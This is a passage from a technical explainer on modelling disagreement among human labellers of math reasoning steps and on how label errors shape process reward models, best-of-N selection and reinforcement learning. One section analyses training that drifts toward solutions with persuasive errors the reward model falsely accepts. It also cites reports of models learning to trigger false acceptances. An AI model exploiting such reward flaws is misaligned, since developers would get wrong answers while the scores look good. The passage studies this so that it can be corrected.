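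Applied to an exam, these models estimate a student's ability, θ, from scores on many questions. For step labels, θ can stand for the quality of a single step, and each label is evidence about it. Suppose an "incorrect" label scores 0, a "neutral" label 1 and a "positive" label 2.

Samejima (1969), in *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, developed the graded response model. It gives the probability that a step receives label *k* or a higher one:

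$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-a(\theta - b_k)]}$$

The threshold $b_k$ is the quality at which that probability is 50%, and *a* sets how steeply the probability rises with quality. The probability of a neutral label is the probability of a neutral or better label minus that of a positive one.

Masters's partial credit model, from 1982, compares neighbouring labels instead:

$$\log\frac{P(Y=k)}{P(Y=k-1)} = \theta - b_k$$

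Here the threshold is the quality at which the two neighbouring labels are equally likely, as Penfield (2014), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*, explains. The same numbers therefore give different predictions. For a step of quality 1, with thresholds of −1 and 0.5 and *a* set to 1, the predictions are:

| | Incorrect | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
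| Graded response model | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Partial credit model | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

Quality is in units of log-odds, and the zero point is arbitrary. Samejima's theory also assumes that there is only one underlying dimension and that scores are independent of each other once its value is known. Step labels may not satisfy these assumptions.

### Labeller severity

Neither model has a term for the person giving the label. Linacre's many-facet Rasch model, from 1989, adds one to the partial credit form:

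$$\log\frac{P(Y_{ij}=k)}{P(Y_{ij}=k-1)} = \theta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

In this formula, $\theta_i$ is the quality of step *i*, $\rho_j$ is the severity of labeller *j*, and $\tau_k$ is a threshold that applies to all labellers. Raising severity by one unit has the same effect on the label as lowering quality by one unit.

Suppose Ana has a severity of 0 and Ben a severity of 1, and both label the step of quality 1. For Ana, the log-odds are 1 − 0 − (−1) = 2 for neutral over incorrect and 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 for positive over neutral. Her relative weights for incorrect, neutral and positive are therefore 1, $e^{2}$ = 7.39 and $e^{2.5}$ = 12.18, and each label's probability is its weight divided by the sum of the three. Ben's weights are 1, $e^{1}$ = 2.72 and $e^{0.5}$ = 1.65.

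| | Incorrect | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (severity 0) | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Ben (severity 1) | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 |

Ana is most likely to call the step positive and Ben to call it neutral. But the difference in their severity explains only a small part of their disagreement. They give the same label 37% of the time, and two labellers with Ana's severity would agree only 48% of the time, because the step is so close to the upper threshold.

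The model also makes strong assumptions about labellers. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), common versions treat raters as equally consistent, and most treat each rater's severity as the same for every subject and unaffected by the order of the work. These assumptions are doubtful for PRM800K, whose labellers were told to judge steps partly by how easily they could check them. A labeller who is rusty in trigonometry might reject many trigonometry steps but be lenient in algebra.

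### Whether neutral lies between incorrect and positive

These three models put all the labels on one scale, with neutral in the middle. This is reasonable if neutral means doubtful, as it does in the main text of the PRM800K paper. But in the labelling instructions, neutral means sound but unhelpful. Under that definition the label mixes soundness with progress, so a single scale is the wrong model.

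Everyone agrees that a step restating the problem is sound, and most labellers who follow the instructions will call it neutral. The partial credit model fits this case poorly. With thresholds of −1 and 0.5, neutral is the most likely label only for steps whose quality lies between those values, and even at the top of that range the model gives a 10% chance of "incorrect". A higher quality would reduce that chance but make positive the most likely label. Moving the lower threshold far down would fit the restatement, but the model would then predict neutral for many steps of doubtful soundness.

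It makes more sense to model two decisions. If *s* is the probability that a labeller accepts the step as sound, and *g* the probability that a labeller who accepts it also sees progress, then

$$P(\text{incorrect}) = 1-s, \qquad P(\text{neutral}) = s(1-g), \qquad P(\text{positive}) = sg$$

For the restatement, *s* = 0.99 and *g* = 0.2 give probabilities of 1%, 79% and 20%. Each decision can have its own scale and severities, so a labeller can be strict about soundness and generous about progress. Penfield also describes Bock's nominal response model, which doesn't require researchers to order the labels beforehand. But it has only one underlying trait, so it can't separate the two judgements either.

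Zheng and colleagues merged neutral labels with positive ones. If neutral means unhelpful, the merged label records only whether a step is sound. But if some labellers used neutral for doubtful steps, merging counts those steps as positive.

### Disordered thresholds

Estimated thresholds can help show whether a middle label is working. In the partial credit model, they are sometimes in reverse order, for example 0.5 for neutral and −1 for positive. Neutral is then never the most likely label, whatever the quality of the step. Its probability peaks at 19%, compared with 51% when the thresholds are −1 for neutral and 0.5 for positive.

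Reversed thresholds could arise because labellers use neutral correctly but rarely, and neutral labels were rare in *PSPO*. They don't show that neutral steps are worse than incorrect ones or better than positive ones. In the example, better steps still get higher labels on average. Ordered thresholds don't prove that one scale is enough either, because people might use neutral often while answering a separate question about progress.

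Reversed thresholds can't occur in the graded response model, because a positive label can't be more likely than a label of neutral or better. A researcher who fits only that model would miss the warning that reversed thresholds provide.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) asked nine AI models to rate social media comments for signs of hate speech. For the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds between the five possible answers were generally out of order, yet agreement on the violence question was high (alpha = 0.758). The creators of the original dataset had found a similar problem when people answered the genocide question, and had merged its five answers into two.

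### Estimating each labeller's error rates

Dawid and Skene's model (1979) assumes that every step has one true label and that each labeller has personal error rates. With two labels, these are the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) describes the model for classifiers, assuming that each classifier has a table of error rates with one row per true class, and that its answer for an item is a random draw from the row for that item's true class.

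If a share π of steps are wrong, and labellers' mistakes are independent once the true label is fixed, the probability that a step is wrong given its labels $z_1, z_2, \ldots$ is

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid z) = \frac{\pi\prod_j P(z_j\mid \text{wrong})}{\pi\prod_j P(z_j\mid \text{wrong}) + (1-\pi)\prod_j P(z_j\mid \text{correct})}$$

Suppose 10% of steps are wrong. Ana accepts 30% of the wrong steps and rejects 1% of the correct ones. Ben accepts 5% of the wrong steps and rejects 15% of the correct ones.

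| Labels | Probability that the step is wrong |
|---|---|
| Both accept | 0.2% |
| Only Ben rejects | 18% |
| Only Ana rejects | 31% |
| Both reject | 98% |

Ana's objection carries more weight than Ben's because she so rarely rejects a sound step. A majority vote would treat the two disagreements alike.

In practice, researchers know neither the true labels nor the error rates. They guess the true labels, estimate each labeller's error rates from that guess, use those rates to update the probable true labels, and repeat until the estimates barely change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends this method when annotators may have different biases. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies it to two AI classifiers of programmers' comments, with 400 human labels to anchor the estimates.

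An extension called GLAD adds the difficulty of each item. In the version that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* presents, the probability of a right label is

$$P(z_{ij}=y_i) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\alpha_j\beta_i)}$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the labeller's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the item is. Someone with an ability of 2 labels an item with β = 1 correctly 88% of the time, but one with β = 0.2 only 60% of the time. GLAD has a single ability for each person, however, so it can't distinguish a labeller who passes errors from one who rejects sound steps.

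Like a majority vote, Dawid and Skene's model can't correct mistakes that labellers share. It can also count differences in convention as errors. If most labellers accept true but unproved claims and a few don't, the few will appear to have high false rejection rates, even if the written rules support them.

### The hierarchical rater model and the idea of a true label

Patz, Junker and colleagues (2002), in *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items*, combined a scale of quality with labellers' errors. They assume that each piece of work has an "ideal rating", ξ, which a rater with no bias and perfect reliability would give. The partial credit model determines how likely each ideal rating is. Actual ratings scatter around it:

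$$P(Y_j=k\mid\xi) \propto \exp\left[-\frac{(k-\xi-\phi_j)^2}{2\psi_j^2}\right]$$

The bias $\phi_j$ is negative for a severe rater, the opposite of the sign in the many-facet model. The variability $\psi_j$ is larger for a less consistent rater. These two parameters separate severity from inconsistency using two numbers per rater instead of a full table of error rates.

Dawid and Skene's model and the hierarchical model both assume that each step has one true label. The many-facet model does not, so if a step is equally likely to be called neutral or positive, neither label is a mistake.

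Some steps fit that assumption better than others. In the pen problem, the arithmetic slip is wrong, but the right label for the unproved claim about squares depends on the rules. If the rules are vague, there may be no true label to recover. Patz and colleagues describe a similar division among psychometricians, some of whom treat performance as a continuum and others as distinct categories.

Even where an ideal rating makes sense, the model estimates it from the pooled ratings. Patz and colleagues describe the ideal rating as essentially a consensus, so mistakes that raters share remain a problem here too.

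### How examiners award partial credit in mathematics

Patz and colleagues tested their model on 557 mathematics papers written by fifth-grade pupils in Florida. Each paper had 11 questions, and each answer received six ratings from a pool of 38 trained raters. For three of the questions, the published counts show how pairs of raters scored the same answers in one part of the study. The percentages and coefficients below are calculated from those counts. The last three columns apply the earlier measure of agreement on errors to each score.

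| Question | Possible scores | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement on zero | Agreement on partial credit | Agreement on full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 to 4 | 77.0% | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.41 to 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0 to 2 | 92.8% | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 11 | 0 to 2 | 99.5% | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

Trained examiners agreed well on answers that deserved no marks or full marks, and less well on answers that deserved partial marks. The difference was largest on question 9, which had three partial scores. Labelers might also find the middle label for reasoning steps hard to apply consistently, although the comparison fits "doubtful" steps better than "sound but unhelpful" ones, because a partial score means incomplete success.

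Severity was a fairly small problem. In the part of the study with these paired ratings, 25 of the 26 raters were more likely to give the ideal score than any other score. Raters differed more in consistency, with estimated variability between 0.05 and 0.78. Rater 16, for instance, had a bias of −0.25 and a variability of 0.72, which imply a 52% chance of giving a 2 to an answer that deserves 2 out of 4. For Rater 13, the chance is 87%.

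Both of these raters had marked only question 9, and they shared 490 answers. Rater 16 gave a 1 where Rater 13 gave a 0 on 37 answers, and the reverse on nine. But Rater 16 also gave a 1 where Rater 13 gave a 2 on 20 answers, and the reverse on only four. Rater 16 was more generous with the weakest answers and stricter with better ones, a pattern that a single bias figure can't represent.

Near-perfect consistency can also be misleading. Rater 38 had a variability of 0.06, but had marked only question 11, where both raters gave a zero to 92% of the answers. Rater 36's variability rose from 0.05 to 0.37 when the team added the remaining ratings of the same papers.

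Exam data from England also suggest that mathematics is comparatively easy to mark consistently. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira estimated the chance that a candidate receives the "definitive" grade, the one implied by senior examiners' marks. It ranged from 0.52 for an English language and literature qualification to 0.96 for a mathematics one. A grade covers a range of marks, so examiners can disagree about individual answers without changing it. The researchers also note that some answers may have more than one legitimate mark.

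Newton's *The reliability of marking of general certificate of secondary education scripts* found the same contrast between mathematics and English in exams from 1994. None of this evidence covers olympiad proofs or labellers with less training than professional examiners.

### First-error labelling as a series of pass-or-stop decisions

Someone looking for the first error reads a step, passes it and continues, or rejects it and stops. Psychometricians have a model for this kind of process, which Tutz proposed in 1990. Penfield illustrates it with a mathematics task in which pupils must succeed at one component before they can get credit for the next. For step labels, let $s_t$ be the probability that a labeller who reaches step *t* passes it. The probability that the labeller marks step *t* as the first error is then

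$$P(T=t) = (1-s_t)\prod_{u=1}^{t-1}s_u$$

False rejections add up over a solution, just as disagreements between labellers do. A labeller who wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of passing all 20 steps of a correct solution, and so flags an error in 33% of such solutions. If the solutions have 40 steps, the labeller flags an error in 55% of them.

False rejections also affect faulty solutions. Suppose the first error is at step 12, and a labeller who reaches that step has an 80% chance of rejecting it. The labeller has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting an earlier step, a 64% chance of marking the right step, and a 16% chance of missing the error.

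Differences in severity grow in the same way. A labeller who is one unit stricter on the log-odds scale passes 94.7% of those sound steps instead of 98%, and flags 66% of correct 20-step solutions instead of 33%. The stricter labeller reaches step 20 in 36% of these solutions and the lenient one in 68%, so if each receives the same number of correct solutions, about two-thirds of the labels on step 20 come from the lenient labeller. Late steps may therefore seem sounder than early ones partly because lenient labellers label a larger share of them.

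The ProcessBench figures suggest a false rejection rate below 2%. The first three labellers unanimously passed 80.1% of the correct solutions to Omni-MATH problems. If those solutions had ten steps each, a false rejection rate of about 0.7% per step would produce this result. The true rate is probably higher, because the team had already discarded the solutions that caused the most disagreement.

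As with disagreements, false rejections that cluster in a few misunderstood problems would affect fewer solutions than these calculations predict.

### Why steps in one solution are not independent observations

The steps in a solution share a problem, an author and usually a labeller. A labeller who misreads the problem may misjudge several steps for the same reason, and a tired one may skim them all. Errors in the solution also carry over from one step to the next.

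First-error labelling also makes the labels within a solution depend on one another, because the position the labeller chooses determines all of them. A 20-step solution can have only 21 patterns of labels, compared with more than a million if each step were judged separately as right or wrong. Uesato and colleagues count every step after the first error as incorrect, so a dispute over whether step 3 is wrong can create 18 disagreements about steps in that solution.

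A large number of labels can therefore contain much less information than it seems to. If *n* labels come in groups of *m*, and labels within a group have a correlation of *r*, a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent labels is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

For PRM800K, with about 11 labels per solution, a correlation of 0.2 (chosen for illustration) would make the 800,000 labels equivalent to about 267,000 independent ones for estimating an overall error rate. The actual correlation could be lower. In Chu and colleagues' data, disputes over soundness were spread across responses about as evenly as chance would predict, although their annotators judged every step instead of stopping at the first error.

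Patz and colleagues raise a related objection to the many-facet model as exam researchers use it. The model treats each rating as new evidence about the pupil, so its estimate of the pupil's ability seems to become perfectly precise as more raters mark the same few answers. But extra raters can only show more clearly how good those answers are. A developer who judges a language model's mathematical skill from many labels on a few solutions would make the same mistake. Using several labellers to check whether one particular step is sound avoids this problem, because the step itself is being measured.

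The team simulated three ratings of each of 500 pupils' answers to five questions. The 95% intervals from the many-facet model contained the true difficulty of only two questions, while those from the hierarchical model contained all five. The simulation favoured the hierarchical model because the team had used it to generate the data, but the result shows that a model's intervals can be too narrow when it ignores this dependence.

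### Applying the models to ratings of AI output

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, fitted a many-facet model to human ratings of news summaries collected by OpenAI. Fifteen people had scored summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI systems, on four qualities, including accuracy and coherence, using a scale of 1 to 7. Agreement was modest, with weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50. The researchers gave each rater separate thresholds so that they could detect a tendency to favour the middle of the scale as well as strictness, and Rater 10 appeared to show both.

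In the raw averages, T5 ranked highest among the AI systems. After the adjustment, two systems trained with human feedback overtook it and also scored higher than the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish say the ranking changed because some systems had harsher raters than others.

That explanation is plausible, but the new ranking is weak evidence for it. The researchers fitted the model separately to each source's summaries after they were unable to estimate a version that covered all the sources together. They also re-estimated each rater's severity in every fit. Separate fits can have different zero points, so their scores are comparable only if the scales are linked. The researchers call the analysis a proof of concept.

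The same problem affects comparisons between people and AI judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one many-facet model to human ratings of summaries and another to AI ratings. Each model can identify the strict raters within its own group, but a severity of 0.5 in one group doesn't necessarily mean the same as 0.5 in the other.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses Samejima's model to test whether an AI judge is consistent with itself. It treats several versions of a prompt, including one with a typo and one that is paraphrased, like different exam questions. A reliable judge should measure the same quality whichever version it receives.

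Sachdeva and Boudol avoided the problem of separate scales by fixing the scores of comments and the difficulties of questions at values estimated from human ratings, and then placing AI raters on that scale. Across 33 AI models, those that did better on a general index of capability tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful (correlation 0.52). If the same happens with step labels, switching to a more capable labelling model may change how strict the labels are as well as how accurate they are.

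## How label errors change what a process reward model learns: the derivation

A PRM trained on raw labels learns to predict labellers' verdicts, including their mistakes. If 30% of labellers would miss an error, training pushes the PRM's score for that step towards 0.3 instead of 0. This often does little harm when developers only compare single steps, because sound steps still tend to score higher. The harm grows when they combine scores over a long solution, pick the best of many solutions or use the scores as rewards.

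### The target for a single step

Take a group of training steps that the PRM can't tell apart, each with one label, and let *m* be the share that labellers accepted. If the PRM gives them all a score of *q*, their average cross-entropy loss is

$$L(q) = -m\log q-(1-m)\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve, $-m/q+(1-m)/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q=m$. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the score therefore approaches the share of labellers who would call such a step correct, even though every training label is 0 or 1.

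Now let *p* be the probability that a step in the group is sound, *a* the false acceptance rate and *b* the false rejection rate. Labellers accept sound steps with probability 1 − *b* and wrong ones with probability *a*, so

$$m=(1-b)p+a(1-p)=a+(1-a-b)p$$

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove that the formula also holds when *a* and *b* differ from step to step. If labellers make both mistakes at the same rate *e*, the formula becomes $m=e+(1-2e)p$, which moves every score towards 0.5. The last column below uses the invented rates *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05, which also appear in later examples.

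| Chance that the step is sound | Target with perfect labels | Target if *a* = *b* = 0.1 | Target if *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Unequal error rates change which steps score above 0.5. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show that the cut-off in terms of *p* moves from 0.5 to

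$$\frac{0.5-a}{1-a-b}$$

With the rates in the last column, this is 0.31, so the PRM would pass a step that has only a 31% chance of being sound.

Other cut-offs move even when the two error rates are equal. When Lightman and colleagues used their large PRM to label data for smaller ones, they counted a step as incorrect if the PRM gave the negative label a probability above 20%. If labellers had mislabelled 10% of sound steps and 10% of unsound ones, a step would have needed an 87.5% chance of being sound to pass, not 80%. The team chose this strict cut-off because the PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels. False acceptances in the training labels could cause such a bias, but comparing the PRM with more labels of the same kind wouldn't reveal a bias from that source.

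### When the ranking of steps survives

If *a* and *b* are the same for every step and add up to less than 1, the target rises linearly with *p*, so the scores are closer together but stay in the same order. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, every step gets the same target, and if they add up to more than 1, the order is reversed.

Real error rates vary from step to step, which can change how the steps rank. Suppose 70% of labellers accept a persuasive counting mistake, like the one in the problem about Alice and Bob's bags, while 40% reject a sound but tedious trigonometry step. The target is then 0.70 for the wrong step and 0.60 for the sound one, so the wrong step ranks higher.

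Menon and colleagues prove that the order is preserved even when error rates vary between steps, provided three conditions hold. The error rates must depend only on how likely a step is to be sound, and they must be highest for steps that are about equally likely to be sound or wrong. The false rejection rate minus the false acceptance rate must also not increase as steps become more likely to be sound.

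This would fit labellers who make mistakes mainly on borderline steps. It fits PRM800K poorly, because the researchers chose persuasive wrong solutions and the instructions let labellers reject true steps for being slow to check.

### Slips, severity and unclear rules

Random slips, such as clicking the wrong button, compress the PRM's scores into a narrower range. More data reduces the random scatter in what the PRM learns, but not this compression. If slips flip 10% of labels in each direction, the score for a sound step tends towards 0.9 however many labels the developer collects.

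Slips also make each label less informative. They multiply the difference between two targets by 1 − *a* − *b*, so a PRM needs roughly 1/(1 − *a* − *b*)² times as many labels to detect it. That is 1.6 times as many if *a* = *b* = 0.1, and 2.4 times as many if *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, derive which steps suffer most. They study the gradient, which determines how far each label moves the model during training. At the ideal model, the gradient's average squared size is proportional to

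$$(1-4e)\,p(1-p)+e$$

For a step with a 98% chance of being sound, a 10% rate of labeling slips raises the noise from 0.020 to 0.112. For a step with a 50% chance, the noise stays at 0.25. Slips therefore add the most noise on clear steps, where training would otherwise be nearly settled. The researchers conclude that once a dataset is large, better labels help more than extra ones. Their argument relies on an upper limit for the error, which makes the conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it. They were also trying to explain results with Monte Carlo labels, not human ones.

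Differences in annotators' severity add a bias that depends on which steps each annotator labels. Suppose Ana accepts 95% of sound steps and Ben accepts 75%. If they share the work evenly and at random, the target for a sound step is 0.85. If Ben labels 90% of the geometry and 10% of the algebra, the targets are 0.77 for geometry and 0.93 for algebra, so the PRM learns to score sound geometry steps lower than sound algebra steps.

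More labels from Ana and Ben won't remove this bias. Assigning work at random would remove the difference between subjects, and hiring more labellers would make the average severity less dependent on one or two people. The bias matters less when every candidate solution uses geometry, because it lowers all their scores, but it can decide the result when one candidate uses geometry and another uses algebra.

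When the labelling rules are unclear, the PRM learns a mixture of the labellers' standards. In the pen problem, suppose 60% of labellers accept the unproved claim that a square has the largest area and 40% want a proof. The PRM's score for that step then tends towards 0.6, although the claim is certainly true. A clearer rule would change this target, while more data would only make the estimate of it more precise.

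### From step scores to solution scores

Small errors in step scores build up in long solutions. Compare a correct solution of 35 steps with a flawed one of 10 steps that contains a single error. If *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05, a fully trained PRM gives every sound step 0.95 and the wrong step 0.30. The product scores are

$$0.95^{35}\approx 0.17 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^{9}\times 0.30\approx 0.19$$

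The flawed solution scores higher than the correct one, and it would outscore any correct solution of 33 steps or more. With perfect labels, the correct solution would score 1 and the flawed one 0.

| How the developer combines the scores | Correct, 35 steps | One error, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.89 |

When labellers stop at the first error, each step's target is the share of labellers who pass it among those who reach it. The product of these targets is therefore the share who would pass the whole solution. In this example, 17% of labellers would pass the correct solution and 19% would pass the flawed one, so the PRM chooses the flawed solution even though it predicts the labellers' judgements accurately.

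This interpretation fails when people label every step. Suppose a solution contains three true but unproved claims, and the same 60% of labellers accept all three. The product of the three acceptance rates is 0.6³, or about 0.22, although 60% of labellers would pass the solution.

In this example, when a correct and an incorrect solution have the same length, the correct one always has the higher product. Solutions to the same problem are often similar in length, which may be why Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the product and the minimum.

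The minimum avoids the length penalty but depends entirely on the lowest score, so it is vulnerable to uneven error rates. Suppose one sound step in 20 is so slow to check that only 25% of labellers accept it. About 83% of correct 35-step solutions contain at least one such step, which lowers their minimum to 0.25. If the flawed 10-step solutions contain these steps at the same rate, a correct solution loses about 53% of comparisons, wins 17% and ties the rest.

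An average is less sensitive to one bad score, but it also hides real errors. Adding 20 trivial true steps to the flawed solution raises its average from 0.89 to 0.93. When training on final answers, Jia and colleagues use a weighted average in which the steps most likely to be wrong count most. A temperature setting moves it between the plain average and the minimum. In their preliminary tests, training with the minimum produced a PRM that gave meaningful scores only at the last step.

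### What stopping at the first error does

If labellers stop at the first step they reject, as they did for PRM800K, a false rejection leaves every later step unlabelled. With a false rejection rate of 5%, a correct 20-step solution gets 12.8 labels on average. If the mistakes are random, the missing labels don't change the PRM's targets, but the PRM has fewer examples of late steps to learn from.

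The effect is worse under Uesato and colleagues' convention, which counts every step after the first marked error as incorrect. A step in a correct solution then gets a positive label only if the labeller has passed it and everything before it. At step *t* the target is

$$(1-b)^t$$

With *b* = 0.05, the target falls from 0.95 at step 1 to 0.60 at step 10 and 0.49 at step 14, so the PRM learns to reject the later steps of correct solutions.

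Taking the minimum doesn't help, because the lowest score is always the last one. For the two solutions above, the minimums are again 0.17 and 0.19, so the flawed solution still scores higher. Multiplying the scores would be worse, because it would count an early false rejection again at every later step. Uesato and colleagues' validation solutions averaged fewer than six steps, which limits the problem in their setting.

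A labeller who misses an error also gives positive labels to later steps that depend on it. In the bag problem, a labeller who accepts the wrong count of five favourable outcomes has no reason to object when the next line divides 5 by 30. The PRM then learns to accept both the wrong count and the conclusion drawn from it.

PRM800K's labellers also knew the final answer, and only 13% of the solutions in the main phase of labelling reached it. A labeller who missed the real error could therefore still tell that the solution was wrong, and might blame a later step. The PRM would then learn from two misleading labels, one accepting the real mistake and one rejecting a step that merely followed from it.

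Softer labels near the marked error could reduce this problem. *SCAN* (2025) replaces the firm positive labels on the last few steps before the marked error with less certain ones. It was designed for Monte Carlo labels, which tend to mark errors too late because the model that continues the solution can correct them. It would also suit labels from people who notice a mistake a step or two late, but not from people who mark an error too early and so reject sound steps.

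### Why best-of-N finds falsely accepted steps

Average label accuracy doesn't show how much harm label errors do, because best-of-N selects high-scoring solutions and false acceptances raise the scores of wrong steps. Suppose 10% of steps are wrong. Labellers who accept 30% of wrong steps and reject 5% of sound ones are right 92.5% of the time, and so are labellers who accept 3% of wrong steps and reject 8% of sound ones. But the first group's labels give the PRM ten times as many falsely accepted steps to train on.

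*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses how such errors affect best-of-N when a verifier either accepts or rejects each solution. Let *c* be the chance that a sampled solution is correct, τ the chance that the verifier accepts a correct one, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If the solutions are independent and the developer submits one accepted solution at random, the chance of success is

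$$S_N=\frac{\tau c}{A}\left[1-(1-A)^N\right],\qquad A=\tau c+f(1-c)$$

The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, and the fraction is the chance that an accepted solution is correct. As *N* grows, the bracket tends to 1 and success can't rise above the fraction. For a hard problem on which 2% of solutions are correct and the verifier accepts 60% of those, the results are:

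| Solutions sampled | No false acceptances | *f* = 0.5% | *f* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 11.4% | 11.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 70.1% | 58.1% | 19.6% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 71.0% | 19.7% |

The three verifiers look similar with ten samples, but false acceptances dominate the result with 1,000, so a developer who tests a PRM only on small samples could miss most of their effect. The limit is also lowest on hard problems, where correct solutions are rare and best-of-N would otherwise be most useful.

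A PRM gives scores instead of accepting or rejecting solutions, but the difficulty is much the same. In one example from Lightman and colleagues, only 0.1% of the generated solutions to a trigonometry problem were correct, and the PRM ranked a correct one first among 1,860. For even half of the solutions it accepts on such a problem to be correct, a verifier would have to accept correct solutions about 1,000 times as often as wrong ones. The team chose this example to show a success, so it doesn't show how often the PRM ranks a correct solution first on such problems.

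The formula may even be optimistic, because it treats false acceptances as independent draws. A language model often repeats a mistake when it attempts the same problem again. If the PRM gives that mistake a top score, sampling more solutions mainly produces more copies of it.

### How reinforcement learning can exploit label errors

Random label errors are less harmful in reinforcement learning than this might suggest. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model a common training method that compares several solutions to the same problem and rewards each with 0 or 1. If *w* is the share of wrong solutions, η the learning rate and σ the spread of the rewards, they derive

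$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{1-a-b}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Here *a* and *b* are error rates for whole solutions. As long as they add up to less than 1, the share of wrong solutions still falls towards zero, but label errors make it fall more slowly.

False rejections slow learning especially late in training. With them, the remaining share of wrong solutions eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t* rather than 1/*t*², so halving it requires doubling the total training time rather than extending it by about 41%.

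Errors can also change where training ends up if developers penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as they often do. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) shows that errors weaken the reward signal but not the penalty, so training settles at a worse balance between the two.

Rad and colleagues' result also depends on every wrong solution being equally likely to be accepted. Suppose instead that half of a model's solutions are sound, and the PRM accepts 95% of them. Another 49% contain ordinary errors, and the PRM accepts 10% of those. The last 1% contain a persuasive error that labellers usually missed, and the PRM accepts 99% of those. The average false acceptance rate is about 12%, but solutions with the persuasive error earn more reward than sound ones.

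In a simple model of such competition, each kind of solution grows at a rate equal to its average reward. Ordinary errors have almost disappeared by time 10, when about 97% of solutions are sound. But solutions with the persuasive error keep gaining slowly and outnumber sound ones from about time 98. A developer who stopped checking after the early gains would miss this reversal.

False rejections make it easier for an error to displace sound solutions. If the PRM accepted only 80% of sound solutions, an error it accepted 85% of the time would be enough. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 58 studies of imperfect rewards, mostly from automatic checkers. Random errors usually slowed learning, while false acceptances that the model could learn to trigger sometimes made its performance collapse.

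### Correcting the loss for known error rates

If developers know *a* and *b*, they can undo the compression. The simplest way is to convert the finished PRM's scores with

$$p=\frac{q-a}{1-a-b}$$

This turns the scores of 0.95 and 0.30 from the earlier example back into 1 and 0, so the correct 35-step solution scores highest whether we multiply the step scores or take their minimum.

Natarajan and colleagues correct the loss during training instead. Write $\ell_1$ for the ordinary loss with a "correct" label and $\ell_0$ for the loss with an "incorrect" label. The corrected losses are

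$$\tilde\ell_1=\frac{(1-a)\ell_1-b\,\ell_0}{1-a-b},\qquad \tilde\ell_0=\frac{(1-b)\ell_0-a\,\ell_1}{1-a-b}$$

These losses, averaged over labellers' mistakes, equal the losses that perfect labels would give. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.05, a rejection counts as 1.46 times the "incorrect" loss minus 0.46 times the "correct" loss. An acceptance counts as 1.08 times the "correct" loss minus 0.08 times the "incorrect" loss, which is much closer to its ordinary loss. Rejections get more weight because these labellers rarely reject a sound step.

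Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, call this a backward correction and compare it with a forward one. In the forward version, the model estimates the probability $q$ that the step is sound, and the training program converts $q$ into the probability of a "correct" label, $a+(1-a-b)q$, before comparing it with the label. The forward version has the same ideal solution as training on perfect labels. It usually worked better than the backward version in their image experiments, possibly because the backward version's negative weights make training less stable.

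Both corrections require error rates that depend only on whether the step is sound. The rates must also add up to less than 1, so that labels are better than chance, and developers must know these rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) identifies the need to know the rates as the bottleneck in practice and proposes a loss that works without them.

Patrini and colleagues estimate the rates from a model trained on the noisy labels. They assume that some examples certainly belong to each class. For step labels, the model's score would be 1 − *b* for a step that is certainly sound and *a* for one that is certainly wrong.

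Poor estimates can remove most of the benefit. In a test with handwritten digits, the team mislabeled 60% of the images of certain digits as a similar digit. Ordinary training reached 53.0% accuracy, forward correction with the true rates reached 97.3%, and forward correction with estimated rates reached 64.9%. On a harder image set with 100 classes, the figures were 17.1%, 68.4% and 15.9%.

With step labels, the estimated error rates would be too low, because the steps that are most certainly sound or wrong are also the easiest to label correctly. Suppose labellers accept 10% of obvious mistakes, so a developer estimates *a* = 0.1, but they accept 70% of persuasive ones. The correction would then change a persuasive mistake's score only from 0.70 to 0.71.

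### Training on the spread of labels

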